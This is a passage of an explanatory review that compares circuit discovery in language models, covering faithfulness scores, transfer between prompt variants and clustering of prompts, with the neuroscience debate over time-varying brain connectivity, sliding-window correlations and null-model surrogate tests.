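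The rule also penalises only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots always passes. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two. If we measured distance from 1 instead, each circuit would fail on the other's lists, because the two-item circuit also does badly on eight items. Some of the overshoot may come from dividing by a small number, because Qwen gets only 68% of the two-item prompts right.

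An older study of IOI in GPT-2 small, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows why overshooting matters. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The IOI circuit supposedly works by suppressing the repeated name, so it should have failed. Yet the average logit gap in favour of "Mary" was 2.72 for the circuit and 2.12 for the full model. With a third "Mary", the gap was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model, a faithfulness of 2.59.

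The ablation caused this result. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes a path into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". When Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on the new prompts, the ablation removed the signal that "Mary" was also repeated. The circuit therefore received only the helpful signal, that "John" was repeated, while the full model received both.

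They then looked for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 edges, and each extra "Mary" added ten more. The new circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.77 and 0.78. The largest circuit contains all the edges of the other two, and on the original prompts its added edges would have no extra "Mary" to start from, so one static graph of 130 edges could plausibly serve all three kinds of prompt.

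Rai and colleagues' rule would have missed this. On prompts with three Marys, the original circuit scores 2.59, compared with 0.78 for the dedicated circuit, so it has no shortfall and would pass.

Independent evidence suggests that models use several mechanisms for entity binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by a question about who loves pie. A model could work out that pie was in the second clause and fetch the second name (the positional mechanism). It could fetch whichever name goes with "pie" (the lexical mechanism). Or it could follow a pointer directly to "Ann" that it had found in an earlier step (the reflexive mechanism). To separate these mechanisms, they copied the model's internal activity from one prompt into another, choosing prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different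 answer.

The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. The researchers then built a causal model that combines the three mechanisms, with strengths that depend on position, and its next-token predictions agreed 95% with the language models' predictions. So a task can involve several mechanisms and still have one static description, as long as the description includes how strongly each mechanism acts in each case.

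This doesn't fully explain the asymmetry in Qwen. The Jaccard index between circuits falls steadily with the distance between items, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbours to 0.41 for the first and last. If the positional mechanism dominates at both ends of a list, we might expect the circuits for the first and last items to resemble each other more than they resemble those for the items in between.

### The same edge at a different token

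Nainani and colleagues' extra edges lead into heads that were already in the circuit, but start from a different token. Most automatic methods wouldn't count them as new, because they add up an edge's scores over all token positions before deciding whether to keep it. This pooling within a single prompt goes wrong in similar ways. Scores of +5 at one token and −5 at another cancel out, and an edge that scores 1 at each of ten tokens outranks one that scores 8 at the only token where it matters.

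Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both effects for IOI in GPT-2 small. Ranking edges in a way that prevented cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different sample of prompts with the same ranking method changed only 3.9%. The effect of favouring edges with many small scores was about as large (17.5% compared with 3.6%).

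To fix this, they score each edge separately at each position, including the links that attention makes between positions. Because prompts differ in length, they have a language model divide each one into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence or the starting year, and add up scores only within a span. The resulting circuits reached the same faithfulness with far fewer edges, and with orders of magnitude fewer on a task about completing a range of years.

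The method still averages over prompts, so it can't separate two mechanisms that work at the same positions. It also requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. Researchers therefore have to sort the prompts by structure before pooling them, which already answers part of the question of how many circuits there are.

In the Qwen example, Rai and colleagues pool over positions, so if the model used the same edges for the last item as for the first, but at a later token, the first item's circuit would contain them. That circuit scores 0.27 on the last item, which suggests that some of the necessary edges are different.

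### Clustering prompts before looking for circuits

If pooling the prompts is the problem, one could first sort them by mechanism. Rai and colleagues propose adding this step and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. For each prompt, they list the edges that together account for 99% of its attribution. They compress each list to 20 numbers, group the prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and find a circuit for each group. They don't give the algorithm any labels for task or variant.

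On mixtures of whole tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, each of the seven clusters gave a circuit that was highly faithful on either sequence completion or IOI, with faithfulness close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other task. Circuits from random groups of prompts of the same sizes were all moderately faithful on both tasks.

Within a task, the results are weaker. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other, 100% of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were placed in a cluster made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The clusters' circuits clearly specialised in different prompts in four of the seven pairs and partly did so in a fifth, but random splits also produced some specialisation in two of the seven. For all the other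 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

K-means returns as many groups as one asks for, whether or not the data contain any, an objection that neuroscientists also face when they cluster brain scans into "states". An automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters typically found ten where there were only two or three variants, so the researchers set the number by hand within tasks. The random splits had the same number of groups, which makes the comparison fair, but someone with a new dataset wouldn't know what number to choose.

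Random splits also control for only part of the objection, because they don't show what happens when the groups reflect a difference in the prompts that has no bearing on the mechanism. In Llama's arithmetic circuits, for example, clustering perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, and the circuits for the two variants had a Jaccard index of only 0.36. Yet both circuits scored 0.93 on sums of two and 0.90 on sums of three, so they are interchangeable by the test of transfer.

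Some surface changes did not affect the clusters. In both Qwen and Llama, entity-binding prompts with commas and those with full stops were spread evenly across the clusters. This supports the view that the one-way transfer between the two formats in Qwen came from a poor circuit. In GPT-2 small, most IOI prompts separated by name order, as they did when Franco and colleagues clustered them by signal, but in the two larger models both name orders shared a cluster.

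Clusters can beat a random baseline and still fail a causal test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) groups heads that are active together, rather than grouping prompts. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the best match between groups was about three standard deviations above what random groupings produced, but ablation did not reliably confirm the groups. The paper concludes that this kind of clustering can propose circuits but cannot discover them. Rai and colleagues similarly call their clusters hypotheses.

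Bayat Makou checked whether the transfer test can detect different mechanisms, using small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs. In six of these models, ablation first confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules then differed both in their edges and in what they could do, whereas the circuits for rare and common tokens had differed only in their edges. Attribution clustering has not been tested in a comparable way. The closest test is the mixture of whole tasks, which is an easy case because those prompts differ in almost everything.

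Even very different circuits don't imply different mechanisms, because one set of prompts can have several faithful circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs for IOI that share only 4.1% of their combined edges, yet both solve the task with perfect accuracy. So two clusters of prompts could have almost disjoint circuits even if the model processes them all in the same way. Testing each circuit on the other cluster's prompts would reveal this, but only if overshooting the full model counts as a failure and the noise floor includes the variation between repeated discovery runs.

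## Why do neuroscientists disagree about changing brain connectivity?

Neuroscientists disagree mainly because their usual measure of brain connectivity is a correlation, which can change from one minute to the next even if the brain's regions affect each other exactly as before. They also want different things from the measure. Some want evidence that the way regions interact has changed, while others are satisfied if the fluctuations help predict behaviour or illness.

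### Three meanings of connectivity

Structural connectivity is the network of nerve fibres that link brain regions, and it barely changes during a scan. Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between the activity of two regions, usually a correlation. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one region on another. Two regions can have strong functional connectivity without any fibres between them, because a third region may drive both.

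In a language model, the weights correspond to anatomy, and ablation measures something close to effective connectivity. The co-activation statistics that Ameisen and colleagues used to build a global graph are closer to functional connectivity. Brain imaging researchers can rarely intervene in a healthy person's brain, so most of their evidence is about functional connectivity.

Lurie, Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity*, compare the correlations to a map and the causal interactions to the territory. Their review brought together researchers from several sides of the dispute, and they complain that inconsistent definitions have confused the debate. For example, the word "dynamic" in "dynamic functional connectivity" means different things in different disciplines. Here the phrase means change in measured functional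 connectivity within a scan, usually over seconds to minutes.

### Changing connections in a fixed equation

Dynamic causal modelling, which Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced in 2003, is a standard way to estimate effective connectivity. In its original form, the activity $z$ of a set of brain regions follows a bilinear equation:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B^{(j)}\Big)\, z + C\,u .$$

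The inputs $u$ describe the experiment. One input might be 1 while dots move on a screen and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 while the participant pays attention to the dots. The matrix $A$ contains how strongly each region influences every other when all the inputs are zero. Each $B^{(j)}$ describes how much input $j$ strengthens or weakens those influences, and $C$ describes how the inputs drive the regions directly. A second part of the model converts $z$ into the signal a scanner would record.

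Suppose the influence of region 1 on region 2 is 0.2 in $A$, and the entry for attention in $B$ is 0.4. The influence is then 0.2 without attention and 0.6 with it. But $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay the same throughout the scan, so a single static model describes wiring that depends on context. The model works like the gated graph of the two-path network, because the input multiplies a signal as a gate does.

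The same example shows why correlations are ambiguous, since they can rise even when the influence between regions stays the same. Suppose region 2's activity is region 1's activity times the influence, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If region 1's activity has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the regions is 0.37 without attention and 0.77 with it. But if the influence stays at 0.2 and region 1's standard deviation doubles, the correlation still rises from 0.37 to 0.62.

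The equation can be used only if the experimenter supplies $u$. In the early scans that started the dispute, participants just lay still, so nobody could say what the context was or when it changed.

### From resting scans to brain states

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of several seconds. In 1995, Biswal and colleagues found that signals from motor areas stayed correlated while people lay still, in a pattern similar to the one seen during movement. Hundreds of studies later found the same few networks in resting brains, according to Lurie and colleagues. These studies typically computed one correlation for each pair of regions over the whole scan, which assumes that the relationship stays constant.

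Around 2010, researchers began to compute the correlations in short sliding windows instead. *Tracking Whole-Brain Connectivity Dynamics in the Resting State* (Allen, Damaraju and colleagues, 2012) set the pattern for later work. Allen and colleagues observed that most research on the resting brain had ignored change over time. Their method computes a matrix of correlations for each window, moving the window forward slightly each time. K-means clustering then sorts all the matrices into a chosen number of groups, and the average matrix of each group is called a state. Researchers can measure how long a person stays in each state and how often they switch.

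*Functional connectivity dynamics slow with descent from wakefulness to sleep* (2019) used the same procedure, with windows of about 35 seconds and seven states. People's connectivity changed more slowly as they fell asleep. Researchers have to choose the number of states, so it is reassuring that other numbers gave much the same results.

Researchers also used the idea of states to think about disease in a new way. *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships* (2021) describes a study by Jones and colleagues, who compared people who had Alzheimer's dementia with healthy people. They concluded that the groups differed in how long they spent in certain configurations, not in a steady level of connectivity. If so, a single correlation for the whole scan would mix several patterns, as a pooled circuit can mix two mechanisms.

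As early as 2013, a review by Hutchison and colleagues, subtitled "Promise, issues, and interpretations", warned of unresolved problems with both the analysis and its interpretation. The same year, another study led by Hutchison reported changing connectivity in anaesthetised macaques, so at least some of the change does not depend on conscious thought. *Connectomics and new approaches for analyzing human brain functional connectivity* (2015) pointed out that correlations vary more when measured over shorter windows, and that this alone could produce all the apparent changes in connectivity.

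### Noise, head motion and sleep

In November 2024, the journal *Imaging Neuroscience* published several short position papers on the dispute. The most sceptical, *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024), argues that sampling error, head motion and arousal (how awake a person is) account for most of the apparent change in connectivity.

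Sampling error is the largest of these in their view. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and a window contains $n$ independent measurements, the estimates scatter around $\rho$ with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The fMRI signal changes so slowly that successive scans are nearly identical, and a one-minute window might contain the equivalent of only 12 independent measurements. If the true correlation between two regions is 0.3, estimates from such windows would have a standard deviation of 0.26. Most would fall between −0.2 and 0.8 even if connectivity never changed.

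Laumann and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation. With less than two minutes of data, the ranges of estimates for true correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 overlapped. Separating 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes. Yet in the 204 recent studies they surveyed, the median was eight minutes of data per person, and 79% used some form of sliding window.

Requiring that the ranges do not overlap is a strict standard, and the simulation covers only one pair of regions. The researchers acknowledge that combining many connections reduces the error, but they have still struggled to get reliable results that way. Measuring how much a correlation varies is also harder than measuring the correlation itself. The variance depends on products of four signal values instead of two, so it is much more sensitive to extreme values.

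Even head movements of less than a millimetre distort correlations across the whole brain. Children move more than adults, and many groups of psychiatric patients move more than healthy people, so this distortion can look like a difference in connectivity between groups. Only 32% of the surveyed studies removed the scans during which people moved.

As for arousal, Laumann and colleagues cite evidence that a third of supposedly awake people enter light sleep within three minutes of starting a resting scan with their eyes closed. Participants had their eyes closed in 46% of the surveyed studies, and only 8% monitored whether people stayed awake.

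Sampling error and head motion change the measurement while the interactions between regions stay the same, but falling asleep changes the brain itself. The sceptics therefore accept that functional connectivity really does change over minutes, with arousal and with the task a person is doing. They doubt that a sliding window can track thoughts, which can come and go in a fraction of a second. They also doubt that passing thoughts at rest would change connectivity more than switching tasks does, and switching tasks has only a modest effect.

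### How much does a task change?

The main evidence on tasks comes from an earlier study that all three sceptics also worked on. *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine people, each scanned on ten different days. Every session included rest and four tasks, such as moving a hand or making judgements about words. The researchers measured the correlations among 333 brain regions and compared the resulting networks.

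Any two networks were fairly similar, even if they came from different people, tasks and days. The table shows how much more similar they were when they had something in common. (The similarities are correlations on a scale that makes them easier to average.)

| What the two networks share | Similarity | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the features common to everyone | 0.56 | 35–40% |
| The person | 0.52 more | 35–40% |
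| The person and the task | a further 0.26 | about 20% |
| The person and the session | a further 0.05 | about 5% |
| The task, but not the person | 0.04 more than the common features | about 5% |

The sceptics summarise this study as finding that task effects shared across people and day-to-day changes each explained about 5% of the variance, while stable differences between people explained 50% or more. The 50% comes from a second analysis, which looked at each connection separately. On average, a person's identity explained 50% of the variance in a connection's strength, the task explained 5%, and task effects that differed from person to person explained another 9%.

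These are averages, and the effect varies widely between connections. For one connection, the task explained 55% of the variance. The average effect can therefore be small even if the effect on a few connections is large, and those might be the ones that matter for the task.

The percentages also depend on who is in the sample. Differences between people make up half the variance only because the study included nine people. Within a single person, task effects would make up about 14 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 28%. This rough calculation from averages suggests that "5%" understates how much one brain changes between tasks.

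The method of comparison matters too. When Gratton and colleagues subtracted each person's resting network from their task networks, the similarity between people fell by 86%, while most of the similarity between networks from the same person and task remained. They also found that maps of brain activity, unlike the correlations between regions, depended strongly on the task. So these correlations can stay much the same while the regions' activity changes a great deal.

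The stable part was also large in other studies. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* (2025) again found that features common to everyone and those specific to each person contributed about equally. *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect* (2024) found that a person's mood that day explained less than 3% of the variance, and in some analyses none.

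None of this directly measures change from moment to moment. For their main analysis, Gratton and colleagues pooled data from five sessions to get a reliable network for each person and task. Pooling averages out changes that last only seconds or minutes. The study is therefore good evidence that the lasting effects of tasks and days are limited, but only indirect evidence about shorter fluctuations.

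### A statistic that researchers invented

Vidaurre (2024), in *Dynamic functional connectivity*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether time-varying connectivity exists, because it is a statistic that researchers invented as a convenient stand-in for neural activity, "not a brain mechanism". On this view, researchers should judge the statistic by whether it helps answer their question.

Vidaurre supports this with an imaginary brain whose activity $X_t$ at each moment follows

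$$X_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(X_{t-1}A,\; \Sigma_k\big).$$

The matrix $A$ is fixed and determines how activity at one moment affects activity at the next. The covariance $\Sigma_k$ describes which regions fluctuate together at the same moment, and it switches among several versions as $k$ changes. One researcher might fit a model with only the switching covariances, while another might fit a model with only a fixed $A$. Neither would recover the true values, because each model omits half of the process. But both would capture something real about the data, and each could be more useful for some purposes.

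In this example, someone who fits the full model can test whether the covariance really switches. In a real brain, the same test would show only that switching improves that particular model, because nobody has a realistic model of how the brain produces fMRI signals. Similarly, two correct linear descriptions of the recurrent network put the effect of context in different places. The argument is weaker for language models, because researchers can check a proposed switch against the real computation.

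A model with states is more convenient for some questions. Vidaurre cites a study in which researchers trained one on people watching a film, then used it to follow the same people's brain activity as they remembered the story. In another study, researchers used states to refine the conventional stages of sleep. A model with one fixed set of parameters might have fitted the data as well, but it would have been harder to use for either purpose.

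### Real change under fixed rules

Much of the dispute is about whether brain activity at rest is stationary, meaning that its statistical rules stay the same over time even as its values change. Laumann and colleagues give the example of a frictionless pendulum, whose position keeps changing while the time each swing takes stays the same. To test whether the rules change, researchers compare real data with artificial data from a null model, whose rules are fixed by design, and often find very little difference.

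Van De Ville and Liégeois (2024) argue in *Dynamic functional connectivity to tile the spatiotemporal mosaic of brain states* that this result doesn't make the fluctuations meaningless. They compare the null model to a robotic hand that can make every movement a human hand can. A recording of a human hand's movements would not stand out from the robot's, but it would still show when the person grasped something.

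Suppose a person switches at random between being alert and drowsy, with the same probability of switching at every moment, and the correlation between two brain regions is 0.6 in one state and 0.2 in the other. This process is stationary because its rules never change, but the correlation does change, and knowing the current state would help predict how quickly the person reacts. A null model that included the switching would reproduce all of this.

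Van De Ville and Liégeois therefore prefer to ask whether the fluctuations are reliable. One way to find out is to show people a film. If connectivity changes at the same moments in many viewers, independent sampling errors are an unlikely explanation. (Viewers might also move or lose interest at the same moments, so the test does not rule out every alternative.)

They also describe a method that does distinguish real data from artificial data generated by a strong null model. It estimates the brief neural events behind the slow blood signal, and the largest of these events almost never appear in the artificial data. But they concede that someone could build a better null model that produces such events too, and call null models "a moving target". So if a null model can reproduce a fluctuation, that is weak evidence that the fluctuation is meaningless, and any difference between the real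 and artificial data shows only that this null model left something out.

In *Rest assured*, Tagliazucchi (2024) argues instead that the brain at rest is inherently unstable, and that the changes in its connectivity come from neurons but are not directly involved in thinking. He points out that other fields of neuroscience regard short-lived coupling between brain areas as well established. His view fits the findings from anaesthetised macaques and partly agrees with the sceptics, who also doubt that connectivity at rest mainly reflects conscious thought.

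### Can small changes predict anything?

A small source of variation can still be the one that matters. Vidaurre gives an example from genetics, where the largest differences in a population's DNA usually reflect ancestry. Researchers looking for the causes of a disease often remove those differences first because the relevant signal is in the much smaller remainder. Similarly, the small changes in connectivity within a scan could contain useful information even though the stable differences between people are large. Vidaurre also cites two studies to support the idea that such changes can sometimes predict behaviour better than static connectivity.

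Chang, Jia and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison in *Neurocognitive characterization of behaviour and mental illness through time-varying brain network analysis*. They scanned 1,417 people aged about 19 at rest and during three tasks, which were looking at faces, trying to win money, and responding to a signal unless told to stop. Using sliding windows and k-means clustering, they identified four connectivity states.

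In the faces task, everyone saw the same images at the same times. The proportion of participants in state 2 had a correlation of 0.85 with the presentation of images that did not show faces. Each window covered only eight scans, so a single person's result must have been very noisy. But sampling errors would not line up with the images across hundreds of people, and the researchers had already removed the direct response to the images from the signal. This is good evidence that measured connectivity can follow a task within tens of seconds.

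They then tested whether the states help to explain symptoms. For each task, they took the 20 connections most specific to it and averaged their strength, either over the whole scan or separately in each of the four states. The four averages explained more variance than the single average for 22 of 23 behaviours. Extra predictors always fit at least as well if they include the same information, so a fairer measure penalises them. That measure still favoured the four averages for 19 of the 23 behaviours. But the amounts were tiny. For problems with peers, the four averages explained 0.71% of the variance and the single average explained 0.07%.

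The differences were larger in a separate sample of 131 patients with depression, 125 with alcohol use disorder and 183 healthy people:

| Comparison with healthy people | Task | Variance explained, time-varying | Variance explained, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Faces | 4.38% | 0.51% |
| Depression | Money | 0.47% | 0.06% |
| Alcohol use disorder | Stopping | 7.70% | 6.14% |
| Alcohol use disorder | Money | 2.67% | 2.06% |

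With about 310 people in each comparison, three extra predictors unrelated to the diagnosis would add about one percentage point on average. The gains in the money task are smaller than that, and the 1.56-point gain for alcohol use disorder is only a little larger. The 3.87-point gain for depression is harder to explain this way, but it may still be too high, because Chang and colleagues do not describe testing these diagnostic models on people who were not used to fit them.

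The result for depression came mainly from connectivity in state 3. That state became steadily more common as the faces and stopping tasks went on, and people who spent longer in it were more often too late to respond in the stopping task (correlation of 0.42). Chang and colleagues interpret it as a state of reduced vigilance. Laumann and colleagues had warned about this possibility, since depression often disturbs sleep. The time-varying measure may have picked up a real difference that the static one missed, but that difference could be in how alert the patients were rather than in how their brains process faces.

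## How do null models test for a change of brain state?

A null model generates artificial scans without the change being tested for. Researchers measure how much connectivity appears to vary in those scans, then check whether it varies more in the real ones. They need this comparison because correlations in short windows vary a lot even when nothing in the brain has changed.

### Twelve samples a minute

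If two brain regions have unrelated activity, their measured correlation will still vary by chance from one 60-second window to the next. Researchers often filter out fMRI frequencies above about 0.1 Hz, or one cycle every ten seconds. Two values per cycle are enough to describe the remaining signal, so each window contains about $2 \times 0.1 \times 60 = 12$ independent samples. The standard error of the correlation is then roughly $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. In a ten-minute scan with ten windows, the highest and lowest correlations will typically differ by about 0.9.

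Scanning faster doesn't add independent samples. The Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, recorded an image every 0.72 seconds. That gives 83 images per window, but after filtering they still amount to about 12 independent samples.

An obvious remedy is to check whether the correlations vary more than sampling error predicts, but this takes far more data than measuring a correlation does. In the terms that Laumann and colleagues use, a mean is a first-order statistic, a correlation is second-order, and the variance of a correlation, which depends on products of four signal values, is fourth-order. For $n$ independent values from a standard normal distribution, the standard errors of the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (statistics of order one to four) are about

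$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}},\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}},\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{6}{n}},\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{24}{n}} .$$

So the fourth-order statistic needs 24 times as many samples as the mean for the same error.

Suppose the true correlation between two regions drifts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the windowed correlations is then $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10$, compared with 0.09 if nothing changes. With ten windows, the standard error of the estimated variance is more than 0.04, over four times the 0.01 difference we want to detect. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 650 separate windows, or nearly 11 hours of scanning. Combining many connections or many people reduces the scanning time needed from each person, but there is very little chance of detecting the drift from one pair of regions in one short scan.

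### Building data in which nothing changes

Ideally, surrogate data would share every property of the real scan except the one under test. The three common methods of generating them preserve different properties.

The static Gaussian null draws every time point independently from a multivariate Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the scan. This preserves the correlations between regions but removes any relationship between successive images. The correlations then vary too little from window to window, because all 83 images in a window are independent and the standard error falls from 0.29 to 0.11. A real scan would look dynamic by comparison even if its connectivity never changed.

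Phase randomisation preserves the signal's slowness. It uses a Fourier transform to write each region's signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, shifts the waves by random amounts, and adds them up again. If $X_r(f)$ is the transform of region $r$ at frequency $f$, the surrogate is

$$\tilde X_r(f) = X_r(f)\,e^{i\theta_f},$$

with a new random phase $\theta_f$ for each frequency but the same one for every region. For two regions $r$ and $s$, the shifts cancel:

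$$\tilde X_r(f)\,\tilde X_s(f)^{*} = X_r(f)\,X_s(f)^{*}.$$

The surrogate therefore has the same power at every frequency and the same correlations between regions, including those at a delay. It loses the alignment between waves of different frequencies. A sudden burst occurs when many waves peak together, so random shifts usually spread the burst across the scan.

Using separate random phases for each region is a mistake because it also destroys the average correlation between regions. Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues (2016), in *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?*, point out that the null hypothesis is then a constant correlation of zero. They found this error in published studies, and a similar one in which researchers paired signals from different sessions. Using separate phases can make the test too strict. If the true correlation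 is 0.6, the standard error in a 60-second window is about 0.18, but the surrogates would have a standard error of 0.29, as for unrelated regions. Real fluctuations could easily stay within that wider range.

Autoregressive surrogates come from a fitted rule. As Asadi, Olson and Obradovic (2021), in *The backbone network of dynamic functional connectivity*, describe it, the activity $x_t$ of all $N$ regions at time $t$ is a weighted sum of their activity at the previous $p$ time points, plus Gaussian noise:

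$$x_t = \sum_{l=1}^{p} A_l\,x_{t-l} + \epsilon_t .$$

The researcher estimates the matrices $A_l$ and the noise covariance from the real scan, picks $p$ successive real time points as a start, and uses the rule to generate the rest, keeping the matrices fixed throughout.

| Surrogate | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Static Gaussian | Correlations between regions at the same moment | All order in time |
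| Separate random phases | Each region's own frequencies | Correlations between regions |
| Shared random phases | Each region's frequencies, and correlations between regions at any delay | Alignment between frequencies |
| Autoregressive, order $p$ | Approximately, correlations at delays of up to $p$ time points | Slower structure that the fitted rule doesn't reproduce |

All four also remove any change in the statistical rules during the scan.

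### From surrogates to a p-value

The researcher then picks a test statistic, such as the standard deviation of the windowed correlations, and computes it for the real scan and for many surrogates. If $B$ surrogates give values $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real scan gives $T$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 999 surrogates, of which 19 vary at least as much as the real scan, $p = 20/1000 = 0.02$.

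Hindriks and colleagues illustrate the test with two simulated signals whose true correlation is constant. In 60-second windows, the measured correlation swung between positive and negative values, with a standard deviation of 0.24. This variation was well within the range of the surrogates, so the test correctly found no evidence of a change in connectivity, even though the swings look striking.

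They also simulated ten-minute scans in which the correlation did drift, over periods of about two minutes. When the drift had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is very large for a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1, the test detected it 69% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the test detected the drift less than 10% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. These detection rates are too high, because the simulation treated images taken two seconds apart as independent.

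In the study's real recordings, from anaesthetised macaques and resting humans, no individual session gave evidence of changing connectivity. Averaging the statistic over sessions or people gave such evidence for most connections. Failing to reject the null for one short scan is therefore weak evidence that connectivity is static.

### What does a rejection mean?

Autoregressive and phase-randomised surrogates are stationary, linear and Gaussian. Real data can differ from them by lacking any of these properties, as Asadi and colleagues note, so rejecting the null doesn't establish that the rules changed during the scan. For example, a region whose response levels off at high activity is non-linear even if it responds in the same way throughout, and a signal with rare large bursts is non-Gaussian even if the bursts always come at the same average rate.

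Even a stationary process can pass through distinct states. *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* (Miller, Abrol and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a signal whose first, middle and last thirds differ in average level, strength and frequency. Each recording starts at a random point in the signal and wraps round from the end to the beginning. Every recording has clearly different episodes, but the process is stationary because all starting points are equally likely, which makes the statistics across many recordings the same at every second. Stationarity describes the whole collection of possible recordings, and researchers usually have only one or a few scans of each person.

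A switching process can also fail the test for a reason that has nothing to do with stationarity. Suppose a signal is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 half the time and 2 the other half. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a signal's standardised values, measures how heavy the tails of its distribution are, and it is 3 for a Gaussian. For this mixture it is

$$\frac{3 \times (1^4 + 2^4)/2}{\big((1^2+2^2)/2\big)^2} = \frac{25.5}{6.25} \approx 4.1 .$$

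With enough data, a kurtosis test would reject the Gaussian null because the signal has two states, even if the rule for switching between them never changes. A few head jerks would also raise the kurtosis.

### The same states in artificial data

*On the Stability of BOLD fMRI Correlations* (Laumann, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) did more than any other study to spread doubt about changing connectivity. The researchers generated Gaussian noise with the same frequencies and covariance as real resting scans, and compared a multivariate form of kurtosis in the two. In the real scans, kurtosis was strongly related to how much people moved their heads. The researchers attributed the apparent change in connectivity to sampling error, head motion and sleep, and the sceptics among them still gave much the same explanation in 2024. They concluded that a single correlation structure may describe the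 resting brain adequately.

They also ran the usual search for brain states on the artificial data. The clusters of windowed correlations were nearly indistinguishable from those in real scans, although the artificial data had only one correlation structure. Sampling error alone produces enough variation for k-means to divide into the requested number of clusters. Finding a plausible set of states is therefore almost no evidence that the brain switches between them. A researcher would have to show that the clusters differ from those in surrogate data, or that they follow something measured independently, such as a task.

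In *Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI*, Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues (2017) applied phase randomisation and an autoregressive model of all regions together to scans from the Human Connectome Project. For most participants, they could not reject the stationary, linear, Gaussian null.

But an autoregressive model preserves the average correlations and also specifies how activity at one moment affects activity at the next. Liégeois and colleagues found that it explained the fluctuations in connectivity significantly better than a model with only static correlations, and also better than a popular model in which the brain jumps between discrete states. So connectivity at rest may fluctuate in a structured way under one fixed linear rule, without any switching between states.

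They also warn against fitting a separate autoregressive model to each pair of regions, a common shortcut that produces more false positives than fitting one model to all regions. Researchers may use the shortcut because the number of coefficients in a single model grows with the square of the number of regions. *LSD alters dynamic integration and segregation in the human brain* used pairwise models because this growth made fitting all regions together computationally infeasible.

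### Do the surrogates contain the dynamics under test?

Miller and colleagues, writing partly in reply to the 2017 study by Laumann's team, object that an accurate model of brain activity is a bad null model for brain dynamics. A waking brain constantly shifts between thoughts, sensations and moods, so artificial data that closely resemble its activity will probably resemble those shifts too. A proper null would have to look unlike any scan of a living person, and nobody can record such data because mental activity continues even during sleep.

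They demonstrate part of this with a signal that oscillates at about 0.08 Hz, weakly at first and then strongly. They generated 60 series of Gaussian noise with the same narrow range of frequencies. Many of these also had quiet and strong episodes, because waves of slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step. If such episodes mark a change of mental state, a test against this null model can't detect the change, because the null model routinely produces the same episodes.

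They also question kurtosis as a measure. A modest increase might reflect unusual brain activity, but a very large one more likely reflects head motion or other noise. A good measure would rise steadily with the evidence for a change in mental function. They recommend looking for episodes with different frequencies and strengths.

The objection is another reason not to dismiss fluctuations just because a null model reproduces them, but it doesn't help us infer mental states from the fluctuations alone. The noise in Miller's demonstration contains episodes that no mental state produced, so an episode in a real scan could arise in the same way. If we also assume that functional changes are always present, as Miller and colleagues nearly do, no resting scan could count against that assumption, and we would need information from outside the scan to test it.

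Liegeois, Yeo and Van de Ville (2021) think null models help characterise the statistics of fMRI signals, but they don't think a measure of brain dynamics should have to pass a null-model test to be considered relevant.

### Events and energy landscapes

Sliding windows blur anything shorter than the window, so some researchers turned to single moments. If $z_i(t)$ is the standardised activity of region $i$, the correlation between two regions over a scan with $T$ time points is

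$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i(t)\,z_j(t).$$

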